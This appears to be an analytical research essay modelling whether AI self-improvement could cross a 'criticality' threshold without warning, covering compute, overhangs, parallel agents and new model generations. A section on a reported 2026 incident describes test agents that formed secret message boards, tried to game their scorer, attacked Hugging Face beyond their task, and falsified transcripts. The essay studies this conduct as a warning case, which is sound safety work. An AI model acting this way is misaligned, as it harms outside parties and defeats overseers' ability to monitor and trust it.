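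Ord thinks loops are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, in seconds, but those gains would probably run out if the model itself didn't change. Developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. In the path Ord considers plausible, growth speeds up while AI shortens the loops, becomes a fast but steady exponential once they can't get much shorter, and eventually plateaus.

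None of this makes the process safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would, as Ord points out, deliver a decade of progress every year. The analysis does add a second quantity to watch for warning, the generation time of AI research. Physics fixes the generation time of neutrons in a given arrangement, but that of AI research could shrink, and a developer can measure it. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report theirs.

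### How many rounds fit into a scale-up

Hundreds of neutron generations fit into a weapon's assembly, and perhaps a hundred thousand into a slow one. In AI, the ratio of assembly time to generation time typically ranges from well below 1 to a few dozen, depending on the scale-up and the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay in the loop at about three months for training a new leading model and at years for building chip factories, while fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can take only days. Scale-ups take from days to months. A developer might move its researchers to a new model in a week, which is less than a tenth of a three-month loop, or expand its compute over a year, which is four such loops.

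This comparison is an inference, and a warning might be missing for a different reason in each case. A weapon's assembly lasts long enough for many neutron generations, but usually no chain reaction is under way to produce them. In AI, plenty of research is under way, but a quick scale-up can finish before one round of improvement does, so any increase in amplification has no time to show its effects. Close to the threshold, even ten rounds may not be enough to reveal the increase, and ten three-month rounds of AI research take two and a half years.

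Slow feedback loops also delay what comes after the threshold, which gives people time to act. If AI research depended on three-month training runs, it would be less like a weapon than a reactor, where an operator who pulls a control rod slightly too far can still put it back.

The order in which loops become self-sustaining matters too. In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that if some AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so years before. A slowly assembled pile behaves this way. Delayed neutrons always contribute to k, so the pile passes ordinary criticality before prompt criticality. In AI, the slow loops might not be running when the fast one takes off. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip production. It also thinks progress is much more likely to accelerate with all three loops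 than with software alone, so AI might not pass the threshold until the slow loops are running. But if automating software research is enough by itself, there may be no slower take-off beforehand to serve as a warning. Christiano's argument could still hold within software, where early systems might improve through long training runs before later ones found quicker methods.

### Why warning signs need time

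The theory of tipping points offers another possible warning, which is that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In a subcritical pile, for example, if the neutron count rises above its normal level, the excess is multiplied by about k each generation. It halves in one generation at a k of 0.5, in about seven at 0.9, and in about 69 at 0.99.

Disturbances that last longer overlap more, so successive readings become more alike and the swings around the average get larger. Ecologists and climate scientists look for both signs in records of lakes, forests and ocean currents, because detecting them doesn't require knowing where the threshold is.

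Both signs depend on the system spending time near the threshold. If k goes from 0.5 to 1.5 within a single generation, the system skips the region where recovery is slow. The signs are also hard to detect when k rises more gradually, because an observer needs a record several times longer than the recovery itself to distinguish a real change from chance. Recovery takes longest near the threshold, where the measurement matters most. With three-month rounds, a disturbance to AI progress would take about 20 months to halve at a k of 0.9, and 17 years at 0.99.

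The growth model gives even less reason to expect a warning from fluctuations. In the version with outside effort, the pace returns to its steady value at a rate of λn, however close θr is to 1, so a disturbance doesn't last longer near the threshold, even if the approach is slow. The pace itself does change, through the amplification. This is an inference from one simple model, and a model with explicit loop times might behave differently, but it suggests that a developer should watch how much progress its effort produces before looking for statistical signs in the fluctuations.

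Having a weaker predecessor doesn't guarantee a warning either. In the opening part of his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky responded to the claim that a slightly less powerful AI will always come first. He said that an almost critical pile had also existed "one hour earlier" than Fermi's critical one. He was right that such a predecessor can come too late to help. But Fermi's warning came from a series of measurements well below the threshold, not from the last pile before the critical one.

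### The three conditions in AI

For a scale-up to skip the warning, there would have to be little activity to amplify, and AI research doesn't meet this condition. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of its research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure how much work AI does, not how much further progress that work makes possible, so they are closer to θ than to the amplification.

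The pace of AI progress can be measured, but the outside source, human research labour, doesn't stay constant as the neutron source did in Fermi's experiments. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. Hiring alone could therefore speed up progress a great deal, with no change in k. An observer would have to allow for that growth before treating faster progress as a sign of approaching criticality.

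**A single step would have to take k from well below 1 to above 1.** In the growth model, more copies of the same AI don't change k. A more capable model could, if it did enough of the work that still depends on people. How large the step would have to be depends on the starting point. At a θr of 0.9, the loop would already multiply the effect of outside effort tenfold, which should be hard to overlook. At 0.3, it would add only about 40 percent, and a developer could easily attribute that to good hiring or a lucky idea. A jump from 0.3 to above 1 could therefore skip the warning.

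Growth too fast for a response is unlikely at first when training runs take three months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, on recent estimates of r, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. That is very fast for a government, but it leaves a developer time to notice and stop. The margin would be much smaller if most of the gains came from fine-tuning and better scaffolds, because a three-day loop repeats 30 times in the three months one training run takes.

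## Could a sudden increase in compute skip the warning?

A developer can buy, rent or move chips much faster than it can train new researchers, so compute is the input most likely to increase suddenly. A new data centre takes years to build and a larger training run takes months, but a developer may be able to move existing chips from serving customers to research within days. Moving chips comes closest to the speed of rapid assembly, but it mostly speeds up research without changing k. A larger training run can change k, but slowly enough for the developer to take measurements during the run.

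### How quickly can compute arrive?

Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes, so anyone building on this scale would probably be noticed.

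A finished data centre can change hands much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company expected more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents in use by Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each new chip counts as one H100, the deal added less than a fifth to that total. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* presents the new chips as a way to serve customers better, so they weren't primarily for research.

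The best evidence that developers can reassign chips within hours comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It uses all its inference machines to serve customers during the day and moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand is low. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's description of this routine. OpenAI moved chips in the opposite direction when its image generator went viral in March 2025. It took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet demand, as its president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. OpenAI hadn't planned for the surge, which suggests that it can move chips without long preparation. But it had few spare chips. Okemwa's *Sam Altman says OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural* quotes Altman, the chief executive, denying that the company had hundreds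 of thousands of idle chips.

Moving chips this way is quick, but it can't increase research compute many times over. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Moving every serving chip to R&D would therefore roughly double its R&D compute, but it would also cut off around a billion users. OpenAI's total compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, so a doubling equals about six months of ordinary growth.

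A developer could enlarge a single training run by more than that. Epoch AI found that final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used a minority of R&D compute, while experiments and other research used the rest. If R&D uses half of a developer's chips and the final run uses less than half of those, putting every chip on that run would make it more than four times as large. The run would still take months, and the developer's other experiments would stop until it finished.

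How the new chips are used matters as much as how many there are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes experimental and inference compute, which help produce better algorithms, from training compute, which directly increases a model's capability. In the growth model, running more copies of an existing AI model leaves k unchanged. A larger training run can raise k, but only once the run is over and the new model is in use. The effect of more experimental compute is less clear, because a shortage of it might be limiting everything else.

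### Has compute ever jumped?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. It also estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Both trends are steep, but they consist of repeated increases, none of which compares with going from well below a threshold to well above it.

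The compute used for successive models has been less regular. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. The reason is post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text (pre-training). From about September 2024, new post-training techniques for "reasoning" models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

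GPT-5 therefore looks like a step backwards if you count only training compute, and a rule requiring new tests whenever a run set a compute record would have missed it. A new method, reasoning, also changed the wider trend in capability. Epoch's index of performance across many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute.

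Had the fivefold trend continued, training compute would have grown 56-fold in those two and a half years. That suggests a large reserve for a sudden increase, and Epoch warned that training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because companies had kept building data centres. But the gap exaggerates how far a new run would exceed earlier ones, because some developers had continued to train very large models, though these weren't clearly the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 that had followed OpenAI's earlier pattern would have used 10^27 operations in pre-training. The largest training run in Epoch's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half as many.

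Even the ordinary trend may be hard to maintain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while they keep taking a larger share of that supply. Longer training runs have also contributed to growth, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit developers may reach around 2027. After that, any sudden increase in a run's size would have to come mainly from more or better chips.

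### What can a developer measure before and during a run?

Before a large run, a developer can train a series of small models and fit a scaling law to the results. This formula relates compute, C, to training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The developer estimates the constants a and b from the small models. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor follows a straight line, which the developer can extend to a much larger run. If b is 0.05, for example, five times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by about 8 percent, and 100 times the compute reduces it by about 21 percent.

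Predicting the next model's training loss resembles Fermi's plot of the inverse neutron count. But Fermi knew that his line would reach zero at the critical point, whereas nobody knows what training loss corresponds to a k of 1 in AI research. A developer could therefore predict the loss exactly and still not know whether the model would make AI research self-sustaining.

Small experiments can also miss effects that appear only at scale. Chan and colleagues accept that extrapolating from very small models is already possible. But they point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. A developer who compared designs only on small models would underestimate the transformer.

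Predicting performance on tasks is harder than predicting loss. Suppose a research task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right. At 90 percent accuracy per step, the model completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 97 percent it succeeds 22 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 61 percent. A developer who records only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a leap, even if accuracy per step improved steadily. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which would make the leap less steep, but a more sensitive measure, such as accuracy per step, could still give an earlier warning.

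*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the commentator tmychow, offers one check of task prediction. It uses benchmark results from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). tmychow used these results to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the trend. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one model, and tmychow made the comparison after OpenAI had released GPT-4.5.

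GPT-4.5 matched the trend, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Coding is a large part of AI research, so even a reliable forecast of average benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how much of that research a model could take over. A scaling law for pre-training also can't predict what the new post-training techniques will add.

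The developer can divide even a very large increase in compute into smaller steps by saving copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and testing them during the run. Suppose a 90-day run uses five times as many chips as the previous 90-day run did. It matches the earlier run's total compute on day 18, which leaves 72 days for measurements between the old scale and the new one. If it uses 25 times as many chips, it reaches the old total before the end of day 4 and five times that total on day 18.

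Testing a checkpoint is also safer than testing a half-assembled weapon, because the model contributes nothing to AI research until someone uses it. The developer can stop training, examine the checkpoint for a month and then continue. In this respect a training run resembles Fermi's pile, where the crew kept neutron-absorbing rods in place between daily measurements.

Checkpoints can make a model look weaker than it will be. A large model part-way through training is usually less capable than a smaller one fully trained with the same compute, and neither has been post-trained yet. To learn what a checkpoint could become, the developer would have to post-train it. Epoch notes that post-training at a new scale takes a lot of experimentation, particularly on larger models, so developers under commercial pressure may be tempted to skip this test.

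### Does a pause make the next step larger?

Opponents of pausing AI development often argue that a pause creates an overhang, a stock of unused compute and ideas. While developers wait, factories keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When training resumes, the first new run uses all the accumulated chips and methods, so the step from the last model is larger than it would have been without the pause.

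Suppose a developer could repeat its last training run today but waits a year instead. On the fivefold trend, the delayed run would use five times as much compute as the last one. Better software could make the step larger. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training compute every 4.5 months, which is about a 6.3-fold gain per year. If both trends continued during the pause, the delayed run would be equivalent to one with about 32 times the compute of the last.

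| Delay | Same training budget, cheaper chips | Compute stays on trend | Compute and software both stay on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 5 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 2.2 times | 25 times | about 1,000 times |

The second column shows the effect of cheaper chips alone, using Epoch's figure of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. It is relevant because one reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would also slow the growth in spending. Epoch attributes the rapid growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to their revenue and funding, and both might suffer if the companies couldn't train new models. The figures in the last column are probably also too high, because a ban on large runs would prevent researchers from testing which of their ideas work at scale.

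During a pause, developers would use the chips to serve customers or run experiments. This is a weaker reply, because when the pause ended a developer could quickly take many of them back, as DeepSeek does every night.

A developer that pauses training will reach a given scale no earlier than if it had continued. But the pause reduces warning because it removes intermediate models that people could have measured and used. The developer could recover some of those measurements by testing checkpoints or by training a few models of intermediate size first. The overhang argument is therefore strongest when developers are racing as a pause ends and go straight to the largest training run they can manage.

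An overhang can also form without a pause. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the compute behind the best models grew slowly. Despite this reserve, the frontier of Epoch's capability index was still rising in a straight line in the November 2026 update.

### Can research labour replace experimental compute?

Extra compute could affect k if AI research were short of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measured how easily research labour can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more compute.

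Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, that suggests compute can easily replace labour. This method gave a σ of 2.58. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as frontier models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't permit a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

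The data can't show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be distinguished from it.

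In their paper, they hold compute fixed and ask whether better software alone could cause an explosion. The effect of a sudden increase in compute is inferred from the same model. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and let s be the percentage increase in total research effort from 1 percent more labour. Progress then accelerates when r × s is above 1, so s plays the role θ had earlier, and r × s corresponds to k.

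If labour and compute are substitutes, s approaches 1 as AI labour grows, and an explosion is then possible whenever r is above 1, even without new chips. A sudden increase in experimental compute would speed up research, but labour would account for a smaller share of the total effort, which would temporarily lower s and move k away from the threshold.

If compute and labour are complements, extra experimental compute raises s and could take k above 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and research compute K and labour L have equal weight, so that total effort is 2KL/(K + L) and s is K/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1 and r is 1.25, then s is 0.5 and k is 0.625. OpenAI could roughly double K by using all its serving chips for research, which would raise k to 0.83. Increasing K tenfold instead would raise k to 1.14, past the threshold.

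The resulting explosion is weak. With λ at 0.6, the tenfold increase in K immediately speeds up progress by 43 percent. Progress then accelerates by only another 3 percent before AI labour has grown 2.5-fold and compute is again scarce enough to bring k back to 1. With r at 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the further increase would be about 35 percent. In both cases the acceleration ends unless the developer keeps expanding experimental compute in step with AI labour.

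The effect also depends on using the new chips for experiments. If a developer increases the compute for experiments and for AI researchers by the same factor, neither K/L nor k changes. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, K is the number of experiments that a developer can run near the frontier, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. A training run five times larger, with no extra research compute, would therefore reduce that number to a fifth and lower k until the finished model could take over more of the research.

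## Could running many copies at once skip it?

A developer with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model almost immediately. Nothing else in AI research can expand so quickly. Extra copies leave r unchanged, so they don't bring the threshold closer, but they could still make the warning less useful. The pace could jump faster than anyone can respond, or a large group of agents could do things that tests on a small group didn't reveal.

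### How many researchers could a developer run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher-day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

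10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Since a researcher-day might take ten times more or fewer tokens, the stated range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much compute to run as today's systems, which aren't that good. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. If expert-level systems need more compute for each day's work, the workforce shrinks in proportion. It also shrinks if OpenAI keeps serving its customers, because the 10^13 tokens include theirs.

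| Compute per researcher-day | Researchers, using all the tokens | Researchers, using a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 20 million | 2 million |
| 10 times more | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 100 times more | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 times more | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The automated workforce falls to the size of a human one only in the bottom right-hand corner, so the conclusion that AI researchers would outnumber human ones is fairly safe. It is much less certain that they would all arrive at once. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If expert-level AI started out a thousand times too expensive, the 20 million would arrive over one to three years, and a developer could observe the effects of each increase. If it were cheap from the start, the developer could go from a few thousand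 researchers to millions as fast as it could free up the chips.

The scale-up has already begun. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal research platform. Even if they all worked around the clock at an expert's level, which they don't, they would supply about 90,000 researcher-days a day, less than half a percent of the 20 million estimated for OpenAI. A very large step is therefore still possible. But a developer that can count its agents can also track how the pace of its research changes as their number rises.

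### The limits of working in parallel

Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million would multiply research labour by 4,000. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, progress in the growth model would run about 145 times as fast, or a year's worth every two and a half days. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, an average of published estimates, a year's worth would take about five minutes. Neither figure is believable when one training run can last three months. Chan and colleagues don't apply their λ to such a jump, and they warn that researchers have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

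In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that it is wrong to assume any amount of labour can work at once. A second factory doubles the number of robots made, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different pieces, have people or machines work on them simultaneously, and combine the results. The tools and methods for doing this, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, limit how much labour research can use at any given time.

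Some work also has to happen in order. A training run consists largely of computations that each need the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. However many copies a developer has, it still has to wait for a run to finish to learn how it turns out.

Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make their agents more varied. He also thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code, experiment logs and even their starting context without years of training. The move from human to machine researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

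Experiments also need compute. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI's research and development had roughly the equivalent of 850,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Shared among 20 million researchers, that is about an hour a day on one chip each, while human researchers at the same company have whole clusters. Most of the 20 million would have to spend their time choosing and designing experiments for a few to run. This helps only to the extent that labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

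Making researchers faster may speed up progress much less than one would expect. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about one of Anthropic's models, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic's own estimate of the productivity gain needed is far higher, about fortyfold by the post's reading. The two figures may not be comparable, and neither is a measurement of overall progress. Both concern faster labour, which also shortens work that must be done in sequence. Extra copies running at the same speed don't shorten that work, so they should speed up progress less.

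Trammell's ceiling also affects the threshold. Let P be the most research labour that can usefully work at once, and suppose that P grows as A^φ, where A is software quality as before. Once there are more copies than P, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(λφ−β), and it accelerates only if

φ × r > 1.

This derivation is an inference and its notation isn't Trammell's, but it reproduces his three cases. If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the labour, and the usual condition r > 1 still applies. If φ is below 1 but φr is above 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If φr is exactly 1, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. With r at 1.25, φ would have to be above 0.8 for progress to keep accelerating, and nobody has a good estimate of φ.

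Copies beyond the ceiling do nothing, so a developer could run a million agents, see little benefit, and conclude that the number of agents is harmless. If only 100,000 of them could work usefully and a new coordination tool then let all million do so, the pace would quadruple the day the tool went into use, assuming λ is 0.6. The tool wouldn't change φ, so the pace would jump again without a crossing. Monitoring only the number of chips and agents would miss this jump.

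### What happens when researchers add agents?

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how far each group got in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size additional agents began to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools changed that size. No one has published quite this experiment, but researchers have varied the number of agents on simpler tasks in several others.

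Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared the two on several benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, every way of organising a team beat a single agent, by 57 to 81 percent. On a web-browsing benchmark, teams whose agents didn't communicate did 35 percent worse than a single agent, while more structured teams did modestly better than one.

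*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20 in an environment where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Most models completed more tasks in total but less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 percent, as agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work on time. A developer that had tested Gemini with only ten agents would have seen almost no sign of this problem.

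At larger sizes the results are worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) put groups of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents through up to 100 rounds of communication, and found that the models it tested mostly could not coordinate groups of 50 or more. It ran each configuration only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. Restricting which agents talk to each other seems to help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that this limits the overhead while keeping the benefits of specialisation, so it counts as parallelization technology in Trammell's sense.

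Those experiments measured output. Two others asked whether agents in a group make different choices from agents alone.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which pairs of agents score points when both pick the same word, and the whole group usually ends up agreeing on one. For one pair of words, single agents running Meta's Llama model preferred the first, but groups of six or more settled on the second. A test with five agents would have missed the reversal. Other changes appeared only in much larger groups, and in one case the outcome didn't become fully predictable until the group had about 10,000 members. Because the researchers couldn't run that many real agents, they recorded how a model responds to every possible memory of past rounds and simulated the group from those records. The simulations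 closely matched direct runs.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, went further and predicted tipping points. They showed agents the opinions of the rest of the group and asked each to choose between two positions. Let m be the first position's lead, from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everybody does). Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first position nearly always followed the same S-shaped curve,

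P = ½ × (1 + tanh[c(m + h)]),

where c is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own bias. (The paper uses β for c.)

With no bias and a small lead, the agents' answers give an average lead of about c × m. The lead fades if c is below 1 and grows if c is above 1, so c acts like k. The comparison with k is an inference, but the threshold follows from the formula. Agents facing a strong majority could also stay stuck in a position they would normally reject. In groups of 50, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds tipped the group on one opinion, and it stayed tipped after the experimenters removed them. On another opinion, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues predicted which opinions would tip from c and h.

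A small test can predict how a large group will behave if it measures how one agent responds to every situation the group might put it in. Fermi did roughly this with uranium. Such a test is feasible when agents choose between two words, but agents with software tools can create situations for one another that nobody thought to test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,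 wrote after six days at OpenAI.

Within a few hours of the first message on the evening of July 8, more than 50 agents had joined an improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Early on July 11 one agent found a first way in, and by that afternoon about 60 percent of the board's traffic concerned the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand and were still active. Over 90 percent of them quickly took part, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

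The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the result would help the others. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

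This is hard to reconcile with the finding that current models can't coordinate 50 agents. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased one that OpenAI considered highly capable, and it had days to work, so the benchmark results may already be out of date. But METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped. The agents interfered with each other's work, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way past the scorer. The check they were trying to defeat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this work improved their scores. The incident doesn't prove that 1,200 agents can do 1,200 times as much research as one.

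### Eight weeks of earlier signs

There were warning signs before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, during a training run. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's repair of the service also wiped the board. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

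Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The managers handling the July outage didn't know what the late-May team had seen. Nobody had put the warnings together to see the trend, as Fermi did by plotting his neutron counts.

The response to the attack was too slow. Participation became nearly universal within a day, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19, eight days after the first intrusion, and didn't connect it to Hugging Face until July 20. Unlike with a weapon, people could have intervened if they had been watching. Still, growth over hours is far faster than the three-month loop of model training, so a developer that plans its monitoring around training runs would be using the wrong timescale.

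### Did the number of agents cause the behaviour?

Most of the agents' behaviour had already appeared on a smaller scale. OpenAI's review of a training run behind the main model found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during training. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and it found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded improvised channels. The choice of tasks also mattered. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

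After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Such a large drop with the same number of agents suggests that the number of agents was not the root cause.

Having many agents had two other effects, however. First, it made it likely that one of them would start. To use invented figures, if one agent in 5,000 would leave a message for strangers, a test with 100 agents would have about a 2 percent chance of including such an agent, and a test with 20,000 would have about a 98 percent chance. The wait for that agent resembles the chance wait for a stray neutron, a part of the nuclear comparison that had seemed to have no counterpart in AI. A small group may look safe only because nothing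 has set it off. Second, once a board existed, the other agents supplied everything a lone agent lacked, including volunteers for experiments that no agent had the resources to run on its own task.

A developer can deal with the first problem without running 20,000 agents by planting a message where a single agent will find it and measuring how often the agent replies or passes it on. If each participating agent draws in more than one other on average, the behaviour will spread in a large enough group. This would be an inexpensive version of Fermi's measurement, and OpenAI already knew from the May notes what to plant. The test wouldn't detect kinds of cooperation that nobody had yet imagined.

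Measuring a large group after the fact is expensive. The board's records ran to about 1.2 million entries, and there were also some 1,300 very long transcripts. The three investigators spent around $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents under investigation left plenty of evidence this time, much of it stated plainly in their recorded reasoning. But they also worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found signs of small-scale success in about 7 percent of those it examined.

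## Could a new generation of models skip it?

Unlike extra copies of an existing model, a more capable model can raise k. It also arrives in a single step, because a developer's researchers use the old model one week and its successor the next. A new generation is therefore the kind of scale-up most likely to take AI research across the threshold in one move. Whether anyone gets a warning depends on how large the step is and on who has measured the new model before researchers start using it.

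Public releases make the steps look larger than they are. A model improves gradually during training, and its developer can test checkpoints, have its staff try the finished model and compare it with versions it never releases. Customers see only the released models. If the best internal model improved steadily by 14 points a year on some scale, customers would see steps of about 2.3 points with releases every two months and 7 points with releases every six months.

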